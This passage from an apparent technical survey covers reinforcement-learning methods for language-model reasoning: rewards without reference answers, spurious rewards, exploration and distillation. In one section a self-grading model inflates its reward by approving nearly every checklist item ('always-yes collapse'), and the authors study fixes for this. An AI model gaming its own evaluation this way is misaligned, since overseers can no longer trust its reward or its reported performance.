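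VIGOR matched or beat training on the true answers, but this may not show that reference answers are unnecessary. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 43.1% on GSM8K before training, far below the smaller model's 67.9%. The larger model could probably have solved many more of these problems than it did, and may have failed because of the prompt or the format of its replies. If so, training that only made its replies more regular would produce a large gain. On MMLU-Pro, VIGOR lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 36.9% to 32.7%, while training on the true answers raised it to 38.2%.

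Confidence rewards also tend to fail in long runs. According to *Checking the Checkers*, every such reward in a large comparison eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

### When a model grades itself

A model can also verify its own replies by judging them in words. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies this for instructions with several requirements, such as writing a list of three points that mentions Paris. A language model turns each instruction into a checklist, and the reward is the share of items that the reply satisfies.

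When the same model wrote and graded the replies, it could increase its reward by grading more leniently. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the grader ends up approving nearly every item. To fix this, they train the grader on replayed earlier examples and on examples with known labels, which bring back outside information about what is correct. They also penalise the grader for approving everything.

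Even a little of that information can help a lot. *Checking the Checkers* describes a variant of majority voting in which the most common answer also had to pass a formal proof check. Training with this variant averaged 35.4% over nine tests, compared with 35.6% for training on the true answers. In another experiment, labelling 20% of the questions prevented collapse, but only when trainers chose those questions carefully instead of at random.

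### Spurious Rewards

The most surprising results came from rewards with no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several deliberately bad rewards, then tested it on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers used as references | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

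A random reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so $\lambda$ and the expected policy gradient are both zero. The gain must therefore come from something else in the training.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Suppose clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits increases. Random rewards raise and lower both tokens' probabilities equally often, but clipping blocks some of these changes, leaving a slight bias towards what the model already favours. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in Python code without running it, and the share of replies that did so rose from 65% to more than 90% under random rewards.

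*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation: the model had seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8%. Random rewards helped the Qwen model on MATH-500 but had little effect on the Llama model or harmed it. On a new set of problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A later study of the model's internal workings, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), also found signs of memorised answers on MATH-500. On the newer LiveMathBench, the gains were marginal and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests the model had learned to format its answers better.

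The size of the original gains also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, for comparing trained models with baselines that were too low. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* likewise found that Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the scores of its base models.

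### Later tests of the two explanations

Clipping and memorisation don't fully explain why random rewards can improve a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the same work shows that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can improve too. Chen, Li and colleagues propose that random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong replies that could be rewarded by chance.

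*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from many stages of its training. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out memorised answers. The version from the end of general pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The version from shortly after the developers switched to more carefully chosen data started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points.

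The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached 59% to 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. Picking the best run would require correct answers, so the averages are the fairer measure of what training without correct answers can achieve.

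In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of the model on the same replies with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of replies and 13.7 with the other, compared with 0.6 and 2.9 for the earlier version. Chen, Li and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because the same wrong replies earned rewards for both versions.

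Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have drawn out an ability it already had. The mechanism is unclear, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

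These results weaken much of the evidence for particular reward designs. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and a gain on an old mathematics test may be weak evidence for the reward used. The survey recommends including random rewards as a control, using more than one family of models and testing on questions written after the model's training data was collected. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared likelihood rewards on both Llama and Qwen, so by that standard their comparison is more informative than those that used only Qwen.

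## What a model can find by sampling from itself

A trainer can reward only replies that the model has sampled, so exploration here means the range of reasoning traces that the model samples often enough for training to use. Any exact text is improbable, so an approach's chance of being sampled is the total probability of all the traces that take it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* that if an approach comes up once in 1,000 replies, the trainer needs 1,000 samples on average to see it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Guided-RLVR* that common sampling settings can rule out an approach altogether. For example, top-p sampling drops the least probable tokens at each step, so an approach that has to begin with one of them never appears.

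### Groups in which every sample fails

GRPO with a binary reward learns from a question only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model's success rate on the question is $p$ and the trainer samples $G$ replies, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of a mixed group as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 8 replies | 16 replies | 64 replies |
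|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When a model's success rate on a question is 1%, more than 92% of groups of eight sampled answers contain only failures, so every advantage in those groups is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the questions that most need new reasoning provide no signal.

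A trainer can get some signal from these groups by giving each failure a reward of −1 and not subtracting the group's mean. Every sampled reply then becomes less likely. If $P$ is the question's success rate, the average update after a wrong reply is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) \,\big|\, o \text{ is wrong}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta P}{1-P},$$

which points in the right direction, because probability taken from wrong replies has to go somewhere. But $\nabla_\theta P$ is usually small when $P$ is small, and most of the probability taken from one wrong reply goes to other wrong replies.

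### Ranking the failures

A likelihood reward can still distinguish between traces when every sampled answer is wrong. *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes this reward as a measure of how well the reasoning supports the reference answer. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. The right method adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 and subtracts the 16 multiples of 6, which gives 67. The table shows four possible traces, with invented probabilities for the answer 67 and the leave-one-out advantages calculated from them.

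| Trace | $p(z)$ | Advantage, binary (all wrong) | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 and 33, plans to subtract the overlap, then stops | 0.04 | 0 | 0.036 | 2.69 |
| Only restates the question | 0.01 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.84 |
| Uses the right method but subtracts 17 and concludes 66 | 0.002 | 0 | −0.015 | −1.30 |
| Adds 50 and 33 and concludes 83 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.016 | −2.23 |

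With one sampled answer per trace, about 95% of the time all four answers would be wrong and the model would learn nothing from a binary reward. The likelihood rewards give the largest advantage to the trace that is one step from the answer. This advantage is tiny under the probability reward, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would raise it to 1.69.

The next two traces are in the wrong order, however. The trace with one arithmetic slip ends in a definite wrong answer, so it makes 67 less likely than a trace that only restates the question does. The log-probability reward would therefore reinforce the restatement and discourage the nearly correct trace. The ranking can also favour a lucky guess, since a trace that says "about two thirds of them" makes 67 likely without counting anything. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that apparent gains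 from log-probability rewards may partly reflect shorter traces rather than better reasoning.

A ranking also cannot favour reasoning that is missing from the group. If all four traces add 50 and 33 without subtracting the overlap, the reasoning term can only rank versions of the same mistake. The reference-answer term may still train the model to write 67 without teaching it why 83 is wrong.

### Base models that catch up

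If training can use only what the model already samples, it may just make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k at large values of $k$. Among mathematics models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Programming and visual reasoning tests showed the same pattern.

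In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 replies per question instead of 8 helped only slightly.

With enough attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the replies to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one reply with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's replies, though this check covered only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

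Other researchers disagreed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites the ProRL experiments of Liu and colleagues as evidence that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. Most of the models Yue and colleagues compared had much shorter training than the longest runs since.

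### What pass@256 can and can't show

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to using a fall in pass@256 as evidence that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a question once in eight attempts, and its true success rate is 1/8, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's replies less varied and so lower the score on other questions. (A single success in eight can also be luck. At a true rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is only 23%, so some of these questions still have room to improve.)

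Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of the newly solved problems may be due to luck, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

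An intervention by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence. When they trained only on groups with no successes, using a reward of −1 for failures, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder tests. Their full method, which also concentrates on questions with few or no successes, matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three tests and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a difference of three problems. Its main benefit was therefore to prevent pass@256 from falling.

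*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes those losses mainly to questions the base model rarely solves. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points.

### New procedures from familiar steps

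Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for new ability, using a task in which they could check every step. A small model first learned rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. GRPO rewarded only the format and the final letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

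The starting model solved none of 32 problems from the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model solved some of them within 16 attempts, although it hadn't trained on those levels. It had found shortcuts on easier problems and applied them to the harder ones. So a trainer doesn't always need a success on the hardest problems, as long as training on easier ones rewards the same steps.

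Fine-tuning on the model's own successful replies improved it faster at first but then levelled off, because many of its shortcuts were invalid. Failures help to filter these out. If $n$ of $G$ replies succeed, and a certain step occurs in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, the advantages of the replies with that step add up to a positive multiple of

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose an invalid step occurs in one of four successes and six of twelve failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because it occurs in a smaller share of the successes than of the failures, but fine-tuning on the successes makes it more likely because this method never uses the failures.

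The result also held for Qwen3-4B, which simplified logical circuits after learning to remove one gate at a time. The starting model rarely solved problems beyond the token limit even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with up to 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

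The token limit creates much of the difficulty in both tasks, so the models learned a shorter way to do something they could already do in small steps. These shortcuts never became reliable in starting models whose pretraining rarely included several reductions in a row.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the related argument that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving steps the model can already perform. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 6 times in a million, and pass@256 is 0.15%. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 11% of the time, and pass@256 is almost 100%. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but in practice it can now solve a new kind of problem.

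*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 reasoning-related features in a model that were inactive early in training and active by the end. This is weaker evidence, because a feature can be inactive even if the model could already use it under other conditions.

### A few decisions per reply

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a trained model's improvement comes from a small number of token choices. At each step, they compared the most probable next token from Qwen3-4B-Base with that from a version trained with GRPO. They sampled from the base model when the two tokens matched and inserted the trained model's most probable token when they differed.

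When the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens and the base model supplied the rest, the output recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. But rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed points lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5% or less, so the position of such words matters.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
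|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| 4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| 4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |
| 8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 68.3 |
| 8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
| 8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

The base and trained 4-billion-parameter models tie at pass@256, and the base model can write 96% of the hybrid's text. Both results support Yue and colleagues. But the other 4% of a typical reply is about 250 tokens, and the base model rarely makes all the right choices by itself. The hybrid's higher pass@256 suggests that the trained model has learned something useful that doesn't show in its own narrow range of replies. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance.

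These findings are compatible with those of Abdulsalam and colleagues. On standard mathematics tests, models of this size mostly become more reliable at problems they could already solve. New procedures appear when the training questions reward parts of the procedure and the starting model can already perform the individual steps. Almost any text has some probability under the base model, so whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

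### Why replies become less varied

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a choice between tokens at 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, even when several approaches are equally correct.

Suppose a model uses a correct approach A 30% of the time, another correct approach B 10% of the time, and wrong approaches otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6. If each approach has its own adjustable score in a softmax, the average gradient for that score is the approach's probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. A's score rises more because the model samples A more often, and the next update widens the gap again.

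Training can narrow the range of a model's replies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 replies to the same AIME problem had an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the trained model. *EEPO* (2025) reports that as Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH and its entropy fell, its accuracy kept rising on MATH test questions but declined on a different competition, AMC 2023.

Adding randomness doesn't fully reverse the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but its pass@k at large $k$ was still lower. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely, can also raise the probability of tokens that make no sense in context.

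### Protecting rare words

Huang and colleagues try to preserve only the useful part of that randomness. They found that GRPO suppresses improbable words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. In their experiments, an entropy bonus also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost", and training collapsed sooner than it did without the bonus.

Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg) discards tokens with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.01, so "wait" at 0.02 is kept and "cost" at 0.001 is discarded. The remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 and form a target distribution. A Kullback–Leibler penalty then discourages the model from eliminating the remaining tokens. The penalty applies only when a sampled token is among the least probable in the batch, is above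 the cutoff, and comes from a reply with a negative advantage.

With Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five mathematics tests, 2.66 points more than earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for 3,000 steps, or 81,204 GPU-hours, without collapsing.

### Sampling, then forgetting

*EEPO* proposes Exploration-Enhanced Policy Optimization, which changes how the trainer collects replies. With eight replies per question, the model writes the first four. If entropy has fallen below a threshold, the trainer takes one gradient step on a temporary copy of the model to make those four replies less likely. The copy writes the other four, and the trainer then discards it and updates the original model on all eight.

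The forgetting step uses the loss $-\log(1-p)$ for each token. The slope of this loss is 10 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.1 at $p = 0.1$, so the step acts most strongly on the tokens the model is most confident in.

| Test (Qwen2.5-3B) | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, stronger entropy bonus | GRPO, more replies | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 11.8 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.9 | 27.9 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
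| AMC 2023 | 20.0 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Average | 9.9 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 26.1 |

EEPO has the best average, but its lead over the entropy bonus comes entirely from the two small competition sets. The entropy bonus does slightly better on the two larger tests.

### Suggesting a strategy

Lee and colleagues widen the search by naming a technique in the prompt. For each training problem, GPT-4o-mini suggests two strategies, such as "Pythagorean theorem", but need not solve the problem. The trainer adds one of them at random to about half of the prompts and leaves the rest unchanged. If an approach has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the suggestion and 1 in 20 with it, the expected number of samples needed to find it falls from 1,000 to 20.

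The model will not have these suggestions when it answers new questions. The NudgeRL method therefore includes an extra term that makes successful replies more likely, and failed ones less likely, when the model is given only the original question. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Replies per question | Average accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
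|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40.2% | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 |

NudgeRL matched the best GRPO run with about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the computation. Randomly chosen strategies worked better than those ranked most helpful, which suggests that variety matters more than finding the best hint. The method uses no outside solutions, but the strategies come from another model.

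*Guided-RLVR* guides the model with single words instead of strategies. A small controller raises the probability of words such as "However" at the start of a sentence when the model is uncertain how to continue. Across two models and two training algorithms, this method beat the strongest alternative by 1.1 to 2.8 points on average. But Yang and colleagues first trained the controller on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so their main results depend on outside text that the other methods did not have.

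### What on-policy training preserves

Reference solutions could provide reasoning that the model would never sample, but training on its own text lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes, which somebody else's solution may not contain. On-policy training may also cause less forgetting of earlier abilities.

For a token with a probability of 0.01, supervised fine-tuning makes an update a hundred times as large as the average update from a policy gradient that rewards only that token. Supervised fine-tuning therefore changes a model most where the supplied text differs from what the model would have written, and those changes can cause forgetting on unrelated tasks that use the same weights.

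Zhang and colleagues had to replace only a small share of tokens, which fits this argument, but they did not measure the same share after supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which models fine-tuned on new material lost earlier knowledge and reasoning skills when the data mixture was poorly controlled. These studies show that supervised training can cause forgetting, but not that reinforcement learning on the same questions would cause less. In the LaTRO experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on reference solutions lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, while training it on its own traces raised it. That comparison is more direct, but it measures accuracy on the task the model was learning, not whether the model kept its earlier abilities.

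On-policy training can also destroy abilities, as the falls in pass@256 show. Rare correct approaches are especially vulnerable because the model seldom samples them, so training seldom reinforces them. The effect also depends on the reward. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a binary reward made Qwen worse at predicting DeepScaleR's reference answers and a log-probability reward made it better, although both methods trained on traces from the current model.

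## Using the answer to guide reasoning that the model writes itself

When a model almost never samples a successful trace, a trainer can use the reference answer to guide the model's reasoning as well as to grade it. The trainer can show the model the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, or give the answer to a copy of the model and use that copy to score each token of a trace the model wrote without seeing the answer.

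### The posterior over reasoning traces

The model's usual distribution over traces, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, is called the prior. The posterior is the distribution of traces given both the question and the reference answer. Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, p(z)}{P},$$

where $P$ is the marginal likelihood. A trace is more probable under the posterior than under the prior if it makes the answer likelier than the average trace does. If the four traces from the earlier examples are equally likely beforehand, the result is as follows.

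| $p(z)$ | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

JEPO's multi-trace bound gives the reference-answer term the same weights for this group. The average of $p(z)$ is 0.38 under the prior and 0.71 under the posterior. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this increase always equals the variance of $p(z)$ divided by $P$, here 0.125/0.378, so knowing the answer doesn't help if every trace is equally bad.

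The posterior is also the ideal proposal for estimating $P$. A proposal is a distribution $q$ from which the trainer draws traces, correcting each draw by averaging $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,p(z)/q(z)$. If $q$ is the prior, a single draw gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. If $q$ is the posterior, every draw gives exactly 0.378. The gradient of the log-likelihood also becomes an ordinary average:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p(z)\big].$$

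This is supervised fine-tuning on posterior traces, each followed by the reference answer.

Those traces are hard to draw. The trainer can let the model write a trace and an answer and keep the trace only if the answer matches the reference, but this takes $1/P$ attempts on average, or 10,000 for a question with $P$ = 0.0001. Writing a posterior trace directly, token by token, would require knowing at each step how likely each possible next token is to lead to the reference answer. A language model will readily explain an answer given in its prompt, but its explanations are not guaranteed to follow the posterior.

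An imperfect proposal still gives a lower bound:

$$\log P \geq \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\log p(z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Tang and colleagues explain that this evidence lower bound is exact only when $q$ is the posterior, and that it reduces to the simple version of JEPO when $q$ is the prior. For the four traces, the bound is −0.48 − 0.50 ≈ −0.97 with the posterior, which equals $\log P$, and −1.93 with the prior. The Kullback–Leibler term penalizes traces that the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone.

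### STaR and TRICE

Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) in 2022. The model first tries each question unaided. If it fails, the trainer shows it the correct answer and it tries again, a step called rationalisation. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the traces that end in the right answer and repeats the process.

In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) interpret STaR as a biased way of maximising the marginal likelihood. When rationalisation fails on a hard question, that question drops out of the training data, although the log-likelihood gives every question equal weight.

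TRICE stores one reasoning trace per question. The model writes the first trace from a prompt that may contain the answer. At each later visit to the question, it writes a new trace from the question alone, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the stored trace if that trace is correct. Once a question with a 1% success rate has a correct trace, it therefore contributes to training at every visit instead of one visit in a hundred. However, the stored trace may be out of date, since replacing it takes $1/P$ visits on average, where $P$ is the success rate.

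TRICE also learns from mistakes by subtracting $\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{z} \mid x)$ for each new trace $\tilde{z}$, where $\beta$ is an estimate of the model's success rate. Like a baseline, this term averages to zero. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, a new correct trace gets a weight of 0.1, while a wrong one gets −0.9 and the stored trace gets 1. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues report better results than with STaR or with fine-tuning on human-written reasoning.

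### RAVR

Reference-answer-guided variational reasoning (RAVR) trains one model to reason both with and without the answer. Lin and colleagues first gave Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions it had failed in eight attempts. For more than half of the questions, the model then wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign that the model knew the answer.

The prompt asks for a first-person monologue that works through the problem as if for the first time, with backtracking where needed and no mention of the answer. A trace $z$ written this way earns

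$$R(z) = \max\Big(0,\ \log p(z) - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\log p(z')]\Big),$$

so it must beat the average trace written without the answer. (For longer answers, RAVR averages the log-probability over the tokens.) If the four traces were the question-only traces, the baseline would be −1.93. An answer-guided trace with $p(z)$ = 0.9 would then earn 1.82, and one with 0.1 would earn nothing.

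A Kullback–Leibler penalty reduces the difference between question-only and answer-guided reasoning. It weights each trace by $R(z)$, so the question-only model learns mainly from traces better than its own. RAVR also trains on question-only traces with a likelihood reward. Maximising the plain lower bound would move the answer-guided distribution towards the posterior, but the clipping and weights change the objective, so Lin and colleagues' proof about the posterior doesn't apply to RAVR's training traces.

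They trained Qwen3-1.7B on general questions and, separately, on mathematics. The figures in the table are average accuracies in per cent over two general tests and four mathematics tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which all replies get the same reward.

| Training data and tests | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | VeriFree | RLPR | RAVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data, general tests | 37.5 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 41.0 | 42.4 | 48.4 |
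| General data, mathematics tests | 37.1 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| Mathematics data, general tests | 37.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Mathematics data, mathematics tests | 37.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 45.0 |

RAVR's largest lead, in the first row, comes almost entirely from the small GPQA-Diamond test, where RAVR scored 40.9% and GRPO 35.0%. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, RAVR scored 55.9% and GRPO 55.2%.

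RAVR with groups of eight traces matched or beat GRPO with groups of 24. The actual reduction in sampling is probably smaller, because RAVR also needs question-only traces. When Lin and colleagues removed the reward for answer-guided traces, the model did worse than with GRPO on both datasets. But removing the penalty that links the answer-guided and question-only distributions slightly improved results on the mathematics data. That penalty is the explicit mechanism for transferring guided reasoning to unguided reasoning, so it is unclear how much of RAVR's benefit on mathematics comes from imitating guided traces.

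### On-policy distillation from a separate teacher

Instead of writing traces with the answer in view, a model can write them from the question alone and get outside feedback on each token. In on-policy distillation, the student (the model being trained) writes a reply, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that reply. A common version gives each sampled token $o_t$ the reward

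$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. A token to which the student gives probability 0.3 and the teacher 0.6 earns 0.69. If the probabilities are the other way round, it earns −0.69. The student gets this feedback even if every reply in the group is wrong, but the feedback also ignores whether a reply is right.

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from RAVR's) adds the reference answer to distillation through a gate. The gate keeps only the positive token rewards in a correct reply and only the negative ones in a wrong reply, so the teacher sets the size of each update and the verifier sets its direction. It removed roughly 40% to 50% of the token updates throughout training. Keeping the opposite tokens instead cut the average score from 49.1% to 44.6%, below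 the 47.8% of plain distillation, so the choice of tokens matters. The gate also prevents the teacher from reinforcing a good step in a failed reply.

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, let the verifier adjust the target distribution instead. For each group of replies, they compute the correlation $c$ between the verifier's rewards and how strongly the teacher prefers each reply compared with the student's starting model, $\pi_0$. The student then learns to match

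$$q(a) \propto \pi_T(a)^{1 + \lambda c}\, \pi_0(a)^{-\lambda c}$$

for every possible next token $a$, with $\lambda$ = 0.25. Suppose there are two possible tokens, which the starting model considers equally likely, and the teacher gives one of them 0.8. If the teacher's preferences agree perfectly with the verifier, the target for that token rises to 0.85. If they are exactly opposed, it falls to 0.74. The verifier's information thus reaches tokens that the student never sampled.

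The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The two teams used different tests and teachers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Student before | Teacher | Distillation | Distillation plus GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 4B student | 42.0 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, 1.7B student | 17.3 | 30.9 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
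| Shi and colleagues, 4B student | 36.0 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| Shi and colleagues, 1.7B student | 31.0 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 53.3 |

Adding a GRPO loss to distillation made almost no difference in either study, while both new methods gained one to three points over plain distillation. Part of Shi and colleagues' gain doesn't depend on the verifier, because always moving the target beyond the teacher by a fixed amount alone reached 65.3% and 52.3%. In about 65% of their groups of four replies, the replies were all correct or all wrong, which leaves the correlation undefined. They used the fixed amount for those groups too.

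### Self-distillation with the solution in view

A model can also serve as its own teacher if the teaching copy has information that the student lacks. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call this on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student writes a reply $o$ from the question. A frozen copy of the starting model has the reference solution $s$ in its prompt and reads the same reply without writing anything. The loss is

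$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, s, o_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

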